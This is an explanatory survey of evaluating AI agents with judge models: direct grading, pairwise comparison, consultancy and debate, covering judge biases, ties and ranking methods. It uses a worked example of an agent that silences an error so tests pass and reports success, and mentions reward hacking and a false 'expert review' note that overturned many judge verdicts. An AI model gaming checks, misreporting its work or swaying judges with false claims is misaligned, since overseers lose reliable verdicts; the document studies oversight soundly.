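# Evaluating AI agents by debate before a judge model, compared with direct grading

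## Scoring an output, comparing two, or hearing a debate

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, then returns a result, such as repaired code or a written answer. Someone has to decide whether the result is right. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) describe the records of such runs as too numerous, long and complex for people to grade by hand. Developers therefore increasingly have another language model, the judge, decide.

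In direct grading, the simplest arrangement, the judge reads one output and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. In a debate, two agents argue opposing sides and the judge names the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, a way for a weaker supervisor to correctly judge the work of a stronger AI. Much of the evidence on when a debate improves a verdict comes from that line of research.

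### One code fix, four formats

Suppose an online shop's checkout crashes whenever a customer types a space after a discount code. An agent edits one function and reports that the crash is gone and all tests pass. Both statements are true, but the agent has only made the program ignore the error, so the customer now pays full price without warning.

| Format | What the judge reads | What the judge returns |
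|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | The request, the changed code and the agent's report | A score, such as 8 out of 10, or a pass/fail verdict |
| Pairwise comparison | The request and two different fixes, A and B | "A", "B" or, in some versions, "tie" |
| Consultancy | The request, the fix and one model's case for it, sometimes with replies to the judge's questions | A verdict on the fix |
| Debate | The request, the fix and the arguments of two models, one on each side | The winner, and with it a verdict on the fix |

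Under direct grading, the judge has to notice the ignored error without help. In a comparison, a second fix that removes the space would probably win. If the second fix were just as bad, the judge would still return a winner or a tie, and neither result would show whether either fix works. A consultant can keep the judge's attention on the passing tests. In a debate, the critic can point to the faulty line and supply an input that shows the lost discount. The agent that wrote the fix, here called the proposer, may get a rebuttal and might argue that the request mentioned only the crash, in which case the judge has to decide whether that is a good answer.

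Yu's review of the field, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), calls direct grading "pointwise" evaluation and describes a version in which the judge works through a checklist of narrower criteria. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when there is too little evidence, which discourages invented verdicts.

Consultancy is mainly an experimental control. It gives the judge extra argument without opposition, so an experimenter can tell whether a debate helps because of the opposing argument or only because the judge heard more about the answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assign the consultant an answer and run each question twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so the consultant defends a falsehood half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant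 defends the answer it chooses, which makes the comparison fairer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with "direct question-answering", in which the judge picks its own answer without help. This baseline is easy to mistake for direct grading, but it measures what the judge knows rather than how well it checks another model's work, so a debate that beats it may not beat direct grading. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has a closer equivalent to direct grading, called openings-only consultancy, in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no argument for it.

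### Why direct grading is hard for agents

Agent records are long, and whether a step is correct can depend on what came before it. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, has runs of hundreds of steps with this kind of dependence. One way to shorten the judge's input is to show it only the request and the final reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much this impairs grading by planting single faults in correct runs on a simulated customer-support desk. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often because its input was identical, so none of those flags reflected detection.

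The same model, given the full record and told to check each step, caught every fault of those four kinds and flagged none of 100 clean runs. It caught only 18% of the unsupported promises that Mohammadi had added to the final reply. The clean runs followed a six-step script, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on records of several hundred steps.

A judge can also have its own tools, such as access to the database or the ability to run code. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tools raised judges' F1 score by 0.13 on average, to 0.72. F1 combines how many successful runs the judge recognises with how often its "success" verdicts are right. But judges with tools can still be swayed by a false claim. Brown and colleagues added one false sentence to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned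 up to 40% of the verdicts that tool-using judges had otherwise got right. In most of the overturned verdicts from the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the correct conclusion, then deferred to the note. A debate is full of confident assertions, so it could easily sway a judge in the same way.

Many agent tasks also lack ground truth, an independently known correct answer. Where a test suite or an answer key exists, a program can do the grading without a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists open-ended research and summarising long coding-agent records among the tasks without ground truth. Users would want debate for tasks like these, but researchers mostly test it on questions with known answers because they need ground truth to measure how well a judge performs.

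Scores also move for reasons unrelated to the work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve judge models mark student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their average severity differed by up to 219 points, although their scores all correlated about equally well with human marks. Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted scores by as much as 133 points. Scores can drift even when the model stays the same. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a hosted judge withdrew 24 of 75 labels when it re-scored the same answers a day later, probably because the software that called it had updated itself and added text before the prompt. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the range of the scoring scale lowered normalized benchmark results by up to 7.5 points.

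A judge can also fail by giving many outputs the same score. When Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced one version of the model Mistral-Small with the next, the new judge gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, and 86% of pairs tied. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so it failed only at turning its assessments into scores. Recalibration cannot fix this, because identical scores don't show which proposal is better. Milder cases are common enough to matter. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of pairs tied.

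Judges have known biases. Position bias is a preference for an output because of where it appears. It affects comparisons and debates but cannot arise when a judge reads a single output. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Length bias and self-preference can affect all three formats.

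The size of these biases depends on the judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie and measured each judge's bias on a scale from −1 to +1. Formatting had the largest effect, with judges preferring text with headings and bullet points by 0.10 to 0.76. Human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Length bias ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter text.

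Soumik found negligible position bias, at 0.04 or less, but tested it with identical answers. This is an easy case because a judge that detects the match will call a tie. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found order effects in judges that read both images and text, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found more position bias in debates than in other formats. The usual remedy is to judge twice with the order swapped. Reasoning before the verdict also helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Qwen model kept its verdict after a swap 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without.

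Judge models have further problems with agent records. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists preferring the longer record, even when the extra steps add nothing, and missing calls to nonexistent tools or calls with wrong arguments.

### The choices that define a debate

"Debate" covers a family of procedures, and two experiments under that name may differ in almost every detail.

Debaters can be assigned sides or choose them. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one of two rival answers to defend, so one always argues for the truth and the other against it. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues (2024), one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose it. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the proposer writes an answer and the critic may agree or disagree with it. This suits agent work, where there is usually one output to check, and the critic does not have to attack a sound code fix. But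 if the critic wrongly agrees, the judge hears no opposing argument.

Debaters can take turns sequentially, with the second speaker reading the first speaker's argument from the same round, or simultaneously, with both seeing only the earlier rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous turns because earlier work found that sequential ones can favour the second speaker. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference, so the size of this effect probably depends on the judge. A critic has to read the fix before attacking it, so only the speeches after that can be simultaneous.

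Debates commonly run for three rounds, though one can be a single critique with no rebuttal. Experimenters usually cap the length of each turn, partly because of length bias. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words a turn and consultants 300, so the judge read at most 900 words over three rounds in either format. Otherwise, a difference in results between the formats could come from the amount of text.

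Some judges only read the transcript, while others can question the debaters between rounds, a format Khan and colleagues call interactive debate. For the code fix, a judge could ask the proposer what happens to a valid code with a space after it.

How to read a result depends most on whether the judge can see the evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the debaters had a short story that the judge could not read, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine, so the debate gave the judge facts it lacked. Elasky and colleagues show the judge both the problem and the answer, so the critic can help only by making the answer easier to check. When the judge can't see the evidence, gains may therefore come from the debaters finding passages rather than from better verification. An agent's judge can be in either position, depending on whether it receives the changed code and the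 full record or only the final report.

### Three uses of a debate, and a discussion that ends in a vote

A judge's decision can be used to rank the debaters, determine whether an output is correct, or provide a reward for training. Each use needs different evidence to support it.

For ranking, the quantity of interest is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's side. Khan and colleagues average it over swapped sides, since some answers are easier to defend, and convert it to Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. The expected win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

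1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of debates. The calculation needs no ground truth, which makes it convenient, but it measures persuasiveness with a particular judge. A debater that wins while defending wrong answers rises in the ranking.

When debate is used to check an output, the judge's accuracy matters, not which debater performed better. Accuracy is how often the verdict matches ground truth. The debate over the code fix works if the critic identifies the faulty line and the judge rejects the fix, even if the critic argues clumsily.

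In training, the verdict becomes a number that the model learns to increase. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times and give the proposer a reward r, the share of votes in its favour, while the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Starting with an accurate judge is not enough, because training also pushes the model towards outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task better.

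"Debate" can also mean multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and often take a majority vote. The models have no fixed sides, and there is usually no separate judge. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate meant to improve a joint answer from debate meant to help a judge assess an answer it might be unable to check alone. Some grading systems combine the two. In ChatEval, which Yu's review covers, several judge models with different roles discuss an output before settling on a rating.

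Results for group discussion do not carry over to debate before a judge, because they show whether models correct themselves under peer pressure, not whether a third party judges better after hearing an objection. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that, across seven benchmarks, a majority vote on the models' first answers did about as well as discussion in most cases. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that discussion always lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions. Both papers relied largely on small models that are now old. Using newer models and opinion questions, Qian found that group members ended with the option they started with in more than 90% of comparisons.

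### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output, such as the fix that hides the error, and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. These terms avoid confusion, because the sources use "false positive" for both mistakes. Mohammadi uses it for a flag on a clean run, while Elasky and colleagues use it for an endorsement of a wrong answer.

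A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many faulty runs a judge misses or how many clean ones it rejects. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. At those rates, if it screened 1,000 runs of which 50 were faulty, it would reject about 31 faulty runs and 314 clean ones. Roughly nine in ten of its rejections would be mistakes, and about 3% of the runs it accepted would still be faulty, compared with 5% before screening. Its accuracy would be 67%, while a judge that accepted every run would score 95% without catching any faults.

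Which error does more harm depends on the use. If a person reviews every rejected code fix, false rejections waste the reviewer's time, while a false acceptance may give customers a broken checkout. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptance is more harmful in training because it teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, whereas false rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

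Debate can shift the balance between false acceptances and false rejections in either direction. A critic gives the judge reasons to reject, which should reduce false acceptances when the objections are sound and add false rejections when they are persuasive but wrong. The second risk appeared in experiments by Brown and colleagues, where, on four of the five datasets, a false note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false note claiming success.

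## Whether comparing two outputs is more reliable than scoring each one

A direct grader scores each output, while a debate judge reads arguments and then picks a winner. If debate outperforms direct grading, either the arguments or the switch from scoring to choosing could be the reason. Pairwise comparison helps separate the two, because the judge picks a winner without reading any arguments. The evidence on pairwise comparison applies most to debates between two rival answers, since a judge that reads a critic's attack on a single output still has to decide whether that output is right.

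### What tied scores hide

Comparison helps most clearly when scores tie. In best-of-N selection, developers generate several answers to one request and keep the one the judge rates highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers. Each request had four candidate answers, and the dataset included a reference score for the quality of each. As mentioned earlier, this judge used about 20 distinct scores and tied on 67% of pairs. The reference scores tied on only 16%.

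The measure of success was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick).

GPT-5 recovered 21%. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept, but much of that correlation came from requests where all four answers were good or all four were poor. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the chosen answer has an average quality of 0.74, no matter how well the judge can tell this request from a harder one.

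The same judge then judged 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. Separate scoring produced ties on 60% of the pairs and comparison on 4%, and recovery rose from 21% with scoring to 61% with comparison. On the 3,662 pairs where the judge's scores tied but the reference scores differed, comparison almost always produced a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could often tell apart answers that it had given the same score. The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but both formats included those easy cases.

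The gain disappeared in a stricter test, where scoring did better than comparing with both judges. When the judge compared all six pairs among four answers, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12%, against 26% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 recovered 69% by comparing and 80% by scoring. Comparing also used at least twice as many tokens. The experiments were small, with 100 requests for one judge and 40 for the other, and GPT-5's 80% is so far from its 21% on the main benchmark that the levels are not comparable.

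Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the format. On a shared sample of 500 requests, GPT-5.2 recovered 69% with separate scores and Llama 3.3-70B recovered 19%. Averaging five scores per answer also reduced ties for first place, from 99% of requests to 29%, but it raised the share of correct picks only from 48% to 51%.

### How many judge calls each format needs

Querying a noisy judge several times can make it more reliable, so the formats can be compared by how many calls each needs. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had two judge models assess six replies to each of 300 personal problems. The judges rated how comforting or challenging each reply was, and how far it supported the person's own decision-making. In one condition they scored each reply separately, and in the other they judged how it differed from a human-written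 reply.

The two judges' assessments of the same reply correlated at 0.36 with separate scores and 0.71 with comparisons. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from educational testing, converts such a figure into the number of ratings k to average in order to reach a target reliability:

k = r(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r)),

where r₁ is the reliability of a single rating and r is the target. For a target of 0.8, separate scores need 0.8 × 0.64 / (0.36 × 0.2), or about 7 calls per reply. Comparisons need 1.6.

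Reliability in this sense means agreement between two models, and both can be wrong. The advantage of comparisons was smaller when Kumar and colleagues checked the judges against the majority ranking of human raters. Comparisons matched that ranking 73% of the time, while separate scores matched it 63% to 69% of the time.

Quality ratings were an exception. When the judges scored the advice for qualities such as truthfulness, tone and potential harm, their separate scores correlated at 0.59 for replies from one model and 0.78 for replies from different models. The same formula gives about three calls for the first case and about one for the second. Comparing and scoring also led to similar results in single training runs on replies chosen for quality. Truthfulness ratings rose by 0.24 to 0.31 points on a seven-point scale with comparisons, and by 0.26 to 0.32 with scores. Perhaps judges have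 a usable standard for a 6 out of 7 on quality, but not on how challenging a reply is.

The difficulty of an exam question may be another property without a familiar scale. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open-weight models judge the difficulty of questions from two medical licensing exams. On both exams, comparisons predicted real difficulty better than separate ratings did. But when Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, rated each question once, its ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.443 and 0.488. The open-weight models reached 0.447 and 0.494 only after Xiong and colleagues combined their comparisons with other features.

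Single comparisons can be unstable too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models as judges. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that comparison, and on 28% of the tasks more than a fifth did. It took an average of 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The test was hard because both answers were good, and their order varied at random between runs, so the disagreement includes position bias. The same judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10, and they often named a winner where their own scores were almost equal.

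### Winners between equal answers

A judging format that rarely produces ties does well when one answer is better but badly when the two are equal, because a tie is then the correct verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the two directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option.

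When two answers are equally good, a judge comparing them often chooses by style. In a further experiment, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers that a judge had rejected to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference then flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had already found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing outputs strengthens judges' preference for length and an authoritative tone. To counter this, they had the judge reason about each output separately before comparing them, which improved its results on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers.

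Both papers used judges that are now old. Tripathi and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, so the 35% may not hold for current models. The formatting preferences that Soumik measured in 2026 suggest the problem persists.

A judge's comparisons can also contradict its own scores. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of differing ability, GPT-5-Chat's comparisons agreed with its scores on 78% of pairs. When all six came from the same model, agreement fell to 42%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 69% to 33%. Ties probably explain some of the disagreement, since similar answers often get the same score. Still, a developer who switches between scoring and comparison may get a different winner from the same judge and not know which verdict to trust.

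The order of the answers also mattered more when they were similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts when the order was swapped on 7% of the easier pairs and 25% of the harder ones. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. They had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question, which reduced these inconsistencies by 16%.

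### Cycles

Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits all three verdicts. Scoring each output separately avoids such cycles because numbers can always be put in order, although that order may be wrong.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such contradictions in comparisons between three models' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo produced them on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23%, whichever models it compared. Newer judges produce them too. For each question with six similar answers, Feng and colleagues had to change about 4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts to get a consistent ranking, though that count includes verdicts that changed with the order in which the answers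 were shown.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models after averaging over all instructions and both presentation orders. Cycles are therefore a minor problem for ranking agents over hundreds of tasks. They are more serious when a developer has to pick one answer to one request, because the winner can depend on which pair the judge sees first.

### When moving the cutoff works as well

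Comparison can also look better than it is because of where scores fall on the scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to assess submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. The model either scored each paper from 1 to 10 or compared papers in pairs, and the comparisons were converted to Elo ratings. On 232 papers, the two methods ordered the submissions about equally well, with rank correlations with human reviewers' scores of 0.42 for direct scores and 0.41 for Elo.

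With a cutoff of 6 for acceptance, direct scoring rejected only 4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66%. The model had put 97% of its direct scores between 6 and 8. The Elo ratings covered the whole scale, partly because Huang and Zhou rescaled them so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10.

They then repeated the analysis on all 11,513 scored submissions, moving each method's cutoff until it rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the human scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Direct scoring's kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112, above Elo's 0.079, and direct scoring used 3 calls per paper while Elo used 12.5. The comparisons had produced scores that suited the original cutoff better, but they had not ranked the papers any better.

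Neither method was good enough to use. A single human reviewer reached a kappa of 0.341 against the other reviewers, and rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either method. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The recalibration requires a known rejection rate, which a developer would usually have to estimate from a sample with human verdicts.

As with Zhang and Yang's judge, moving a cutoff cannot separate outputs that have the same score. In the sample of 232 papers, 87 shared the highest direct score, so no cutoff could have selected the best 20. Before replacing scores with comparisons, a developer can count how often the judge gives the same score to outputs known to differ in quality. If ties are rare and the scores are merely too high, changing the cutoff is simpler.

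### Turning wins into a ranking

Comparisons produce wins and losses, and it takes a further step to turn them into a ranking. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

A program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose a judge compares three agents, A, B and C, on 60 tasks per pair. If C's strength s is set at 0, the best fit gives B a strength of 0.41 and A a strength of 1.10, so exp(s) is 3 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C.

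| Pair | Observed wins | Win probability in the model | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40 to 20 | 3 / (3 + 1.5) = 67% | 120 |
| A against C | 45 to 15 | 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% | 191 |
| B against C | 36 to 24 | 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60% | 70 |

The model can also estimate the odds for a match that never took place. If A and C had never met, multiplying A's odds of 2 to 1 against B by B's odds of 1.5 to 1 against C would give A odds of 3 to 1 against C, which is again 75%. This is useful because comparing every pair requires many more matches as the number of agents grows.

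These results were invented to fit the model exactly, but a cycle would not fit. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 40 to 20, every agent has 60 wins and 60 losses. The model then gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of winning each match, although one agent in each pair won 67% of the matches. The ranking doesn't show the cycle, so it makes sense to report the number of cycles beside it.

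Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale, but developers often calculate them one match at a time. After each match, an agent's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, E is the expected result, and K scales the change. With K = 32, a common choice, the winner of a match between two equally rated agents gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. The final ratings depend on the order of the matches, unlike those from a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the results together.

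The judge's preference can enter the model as a probability instead of a win or loss. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) first average the judge's probabilities over the two presentation orders to reduce position bias. If the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the model receives 55%. With several judges, they also estimate how consistent each one is and give the less consistent ones less influence. Their method ranked texts more accurately than a plain average of the judges, without human labels.

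### Whether the winner is good enough

Adding 1 to all three strengths in the example would leave every win probability unchanged, so the ranking would look the same whether all three agents were excellent or useless. Similarly, when one broken code fix wins against another, the win does not show that either works.

A fixed reference output, or anchor, partly solves this problem. The judge compares every agent's output with it, which makes the agents' win rates comparable. If a person has checked that the reference is acceptable, an output that beats it is probably acceptable too. A loss is harder to interpret, because a sound code fix can lose to a neater one. For a pass/fail decision, the reference should therefore be close to the lowest standard the developer would accept.

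When models are ranked by comparing each one with a single anchor model, a mid-ranked anchor works best. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the anchor on a benchmark of 750 requests. They checked the resulting rankings against one built from comparisons between all pairs of models, about 870,000 comparisons in total across five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the anchor gave a rank correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking. Using o3, the strongest model, gave 0.82, the lowest correlation for any anchor.

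The reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests. If two agents both lose to the anchor, the result does not show which of them is better. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of results on average separated a given pair of agents, and the best anchor reached only 61%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a benchmark needs 617 tasks that separate two agents to detect that one is better when it wins 55% of them. At these rates, that requires about 1,000 to 1,400 tasks in total, more than the benchmark contained.

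Xu and colleagues found that rankings also changed with the choice of anchor, and that comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model brought the ranking closer to human votes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are only two or three agents, and using an anchor mainly where there is a natural one, such as the system a new version is meant to replace.

Another option is to show the judge reference outputs with known scores before it scores a new one. Huang and Zhou tried this with the three most similar papers from an earlier conference. The model's scores were about 2.5 points too high on average, compared with 2.1 without the references, and their correlation with human scores fell from 0.42 to 0.37. Huang and Zhou attribute this mainly to the narrow range of the reference scores, which covered little of the scale the model was supposed to use.

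## Ranking agents by having them debate each other

Pairwise comparison ranks agents by outputs they have already produced. A developer can instead have the agents debate each other and rank them by their wins, again with Elo ratings or a Bradley-Terry fit. A win then depends on how well an agent argues as well as on what it knows.

### The debate example on AgentBeats

AgentBeats is an open platform on which the evaluator is itself an agent. According to *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), most existing benchmarks run models inside a fixed program and so mainly test the underlying language model. The evaluator and the agents under test exchange messages through A2A, a standard protocol for communication between agents. A developer can connect an agent to the protocol once and enter it in many benchmarks (*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, 2026). *AgentBeats* reports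 that a five-month competition drew 298 evaluating agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to test.

The tutorial from AgentBeats uses a debate as its worked example:

1. A small client program sends the evaluating agent, DebateJudge, a request. It contains the network address of the agent in each role and the settings for the session, such as the topic.
2. DebateJudge asks the two debaters for speeches in turn and forwards each speech to the client, so a developer can follow the debate.
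3. After the last speech, DebateJudge has a language model assess which debater did better.
4. DebateJudge returns a results file with the winner.

In the sample results file in the AgentBeats documentation, each debater is scored on emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance to the topic, but not on whether their arguments are true. The debater arguing in favour wins 3.6 to 3.5. The two have identical scores except on emotional appeal, where the winner has 0.8 and the loser 0.7.

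The sample leaderboard adds up each agent's wins and losses in both roles without checking that the agent argued each side equally often, so an agent could rank higher because it mostly got the easier side. AgentBeats calls the debate a toy example and gives no cost for it, though it suggests a $10 spending limit for a developer using an API key for a single agent. Anyone adapting the example for real use would need to replace the criteria and balance the roles.

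### Twenty-five topics, argued from both sides

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) used a similar procedure to rank nine models, from Llama-2-7b to GPT-4. The models argued over 25 topics, such as whether homework is beneficial. Each pair debated every topic twice, swapping sides the second time, for 50 debates per pair and 1,800 in total. Each model gave two speeches per debate. GPT-4 then scored each side from 1 to 10 and named a winner. Its prompt listed seven criteria: clarity, factuality, rebuttal, logical consistency, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence.

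The resulting ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes. The two rankings put 3 of the 36 pairs of models in opposite order, a normalized Kendall tau distance of 0.083. Moniri and colleagues give no cost, but each debate took five model calls, so the whole ranking took about 9,000 calls.

About half of the topics ended in a draw over the two debates. When Llama-2-7b debated Llama-2-13b, they drew on 19 of the 25 topics, and on all 19 the same side won both times, whichever model argued it. When Llama-2-7b debated a copy of itself, the same side won both debates on 24 topics. Side 1 always spoke first, so speaking order might explain these results. But side 1 won on some topics and side 2 on others, which suggests that the topic mattered more than the order.

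The judge may already have had an opinion on many of these questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste. As judges, the models tended to take a side even when they could call a tie. In debates, they tended to keep their initial stance regardless of who was debating. Having the debaters swap sides stops the judge's opinion from favouring either of them, but debates decided by that opinion contribute nothing to the ranking.

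Moniri and colleagues also had three students each judge 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b. The students picked the same winner as GPT-4 81% of the time. The two models tied on most of their topics, so the agreement may partly reflect a shared view of which side was easier to defend.

### Auto-Arena

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the candidates answer a question before they argue. An examiner model writes questions in eight categories, including maths, coding, writing and role-play. In the first round, candidate A answers, B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question aimed at a weakness, and A responds. They switch roles in the second round, and in the third each attacks the other's earlier answers.

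A committee of the five highest-ranked models at that point in the tournament, excluding the two candidates and any model from their families, then decides the outcome. Each judge writes a verdict, reads the other verdicts and may change its own before the majority vote.

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues ranked nine models. To save money, they had each model debate only four opponents of similar rank, 40 times each, for a total of 720 debates. The experiment cost about $45, or $5 per model. They estimate a cost of $0.22 per question if every model involved were priced like GPT-4o, with the committee accounting for the largest share.

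The ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena's scores. When the committee saw only the candidates' first answers, the correlation was 0.867. That condition is a pairwise comparison with a committee as judge, so the difference estimates what the debate itself added. For nine models, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 120,

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The two results correspond to Σd² of 10 and 16. Starting from two identical rankings, exchanging two neighbouring models in one of them adds 2. The debates therefore improved the ranking by about as much as correcting three such exchanges, which is a small gain to infer from nine models. With six more models added, the full method reached 0.921.

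Without the committee's discussion, the correlation was 0.883. Discussion also raised the rate of agreement between two judges from 53% to 64%. But the judges had read one another's verdicts by then, so some may have changed their own just to match the others.

### Exam questions turned into debates

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) converts existing benchmarks into debates. Cao and Zhao took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and removed the wrong options. One model receives the official answer and defends it. The other is told in its prompt that this answer is incorrect, and must propose and defend an alternative. GPT-4o judges the debate without knowing the official answer. A debate lasts two to five rounds. If the judge has not chosen a winner after five rounds, the model defending the official answer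 wins.

Every pair of the eleven models debated in both roles, for a total of 5,500 debates. DeepSeek V3 won 759 of its 1,000 debates, and Mistral 7B won 230. Cao and Zhao compared the debate ranking with the models' ordinary accuracy on the same questions. Most models moved by only one or two places, and the rank correlation was 0.89. Mixtral 8×7B moved the furthest, rising three places to seventh in the debate ranking, although it had answered only 38% of the questions correctly.

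The debates were mainly meant to resist contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training. Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 questions, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. It then won only 46% of its debates against the original version, and its win rate against DeepSeek V3 went from 17% to 16%. Cao and Zhao conclude that the training made it a worse debater, but each rate comes from only 100 debates, so it is safer to conclude that it did not improve. That result is still useful, because the same training raised its score on the ordinary test by 32 points. The format is partly responsible, since the defender is given the official answer and gains nothing from having memorised it.

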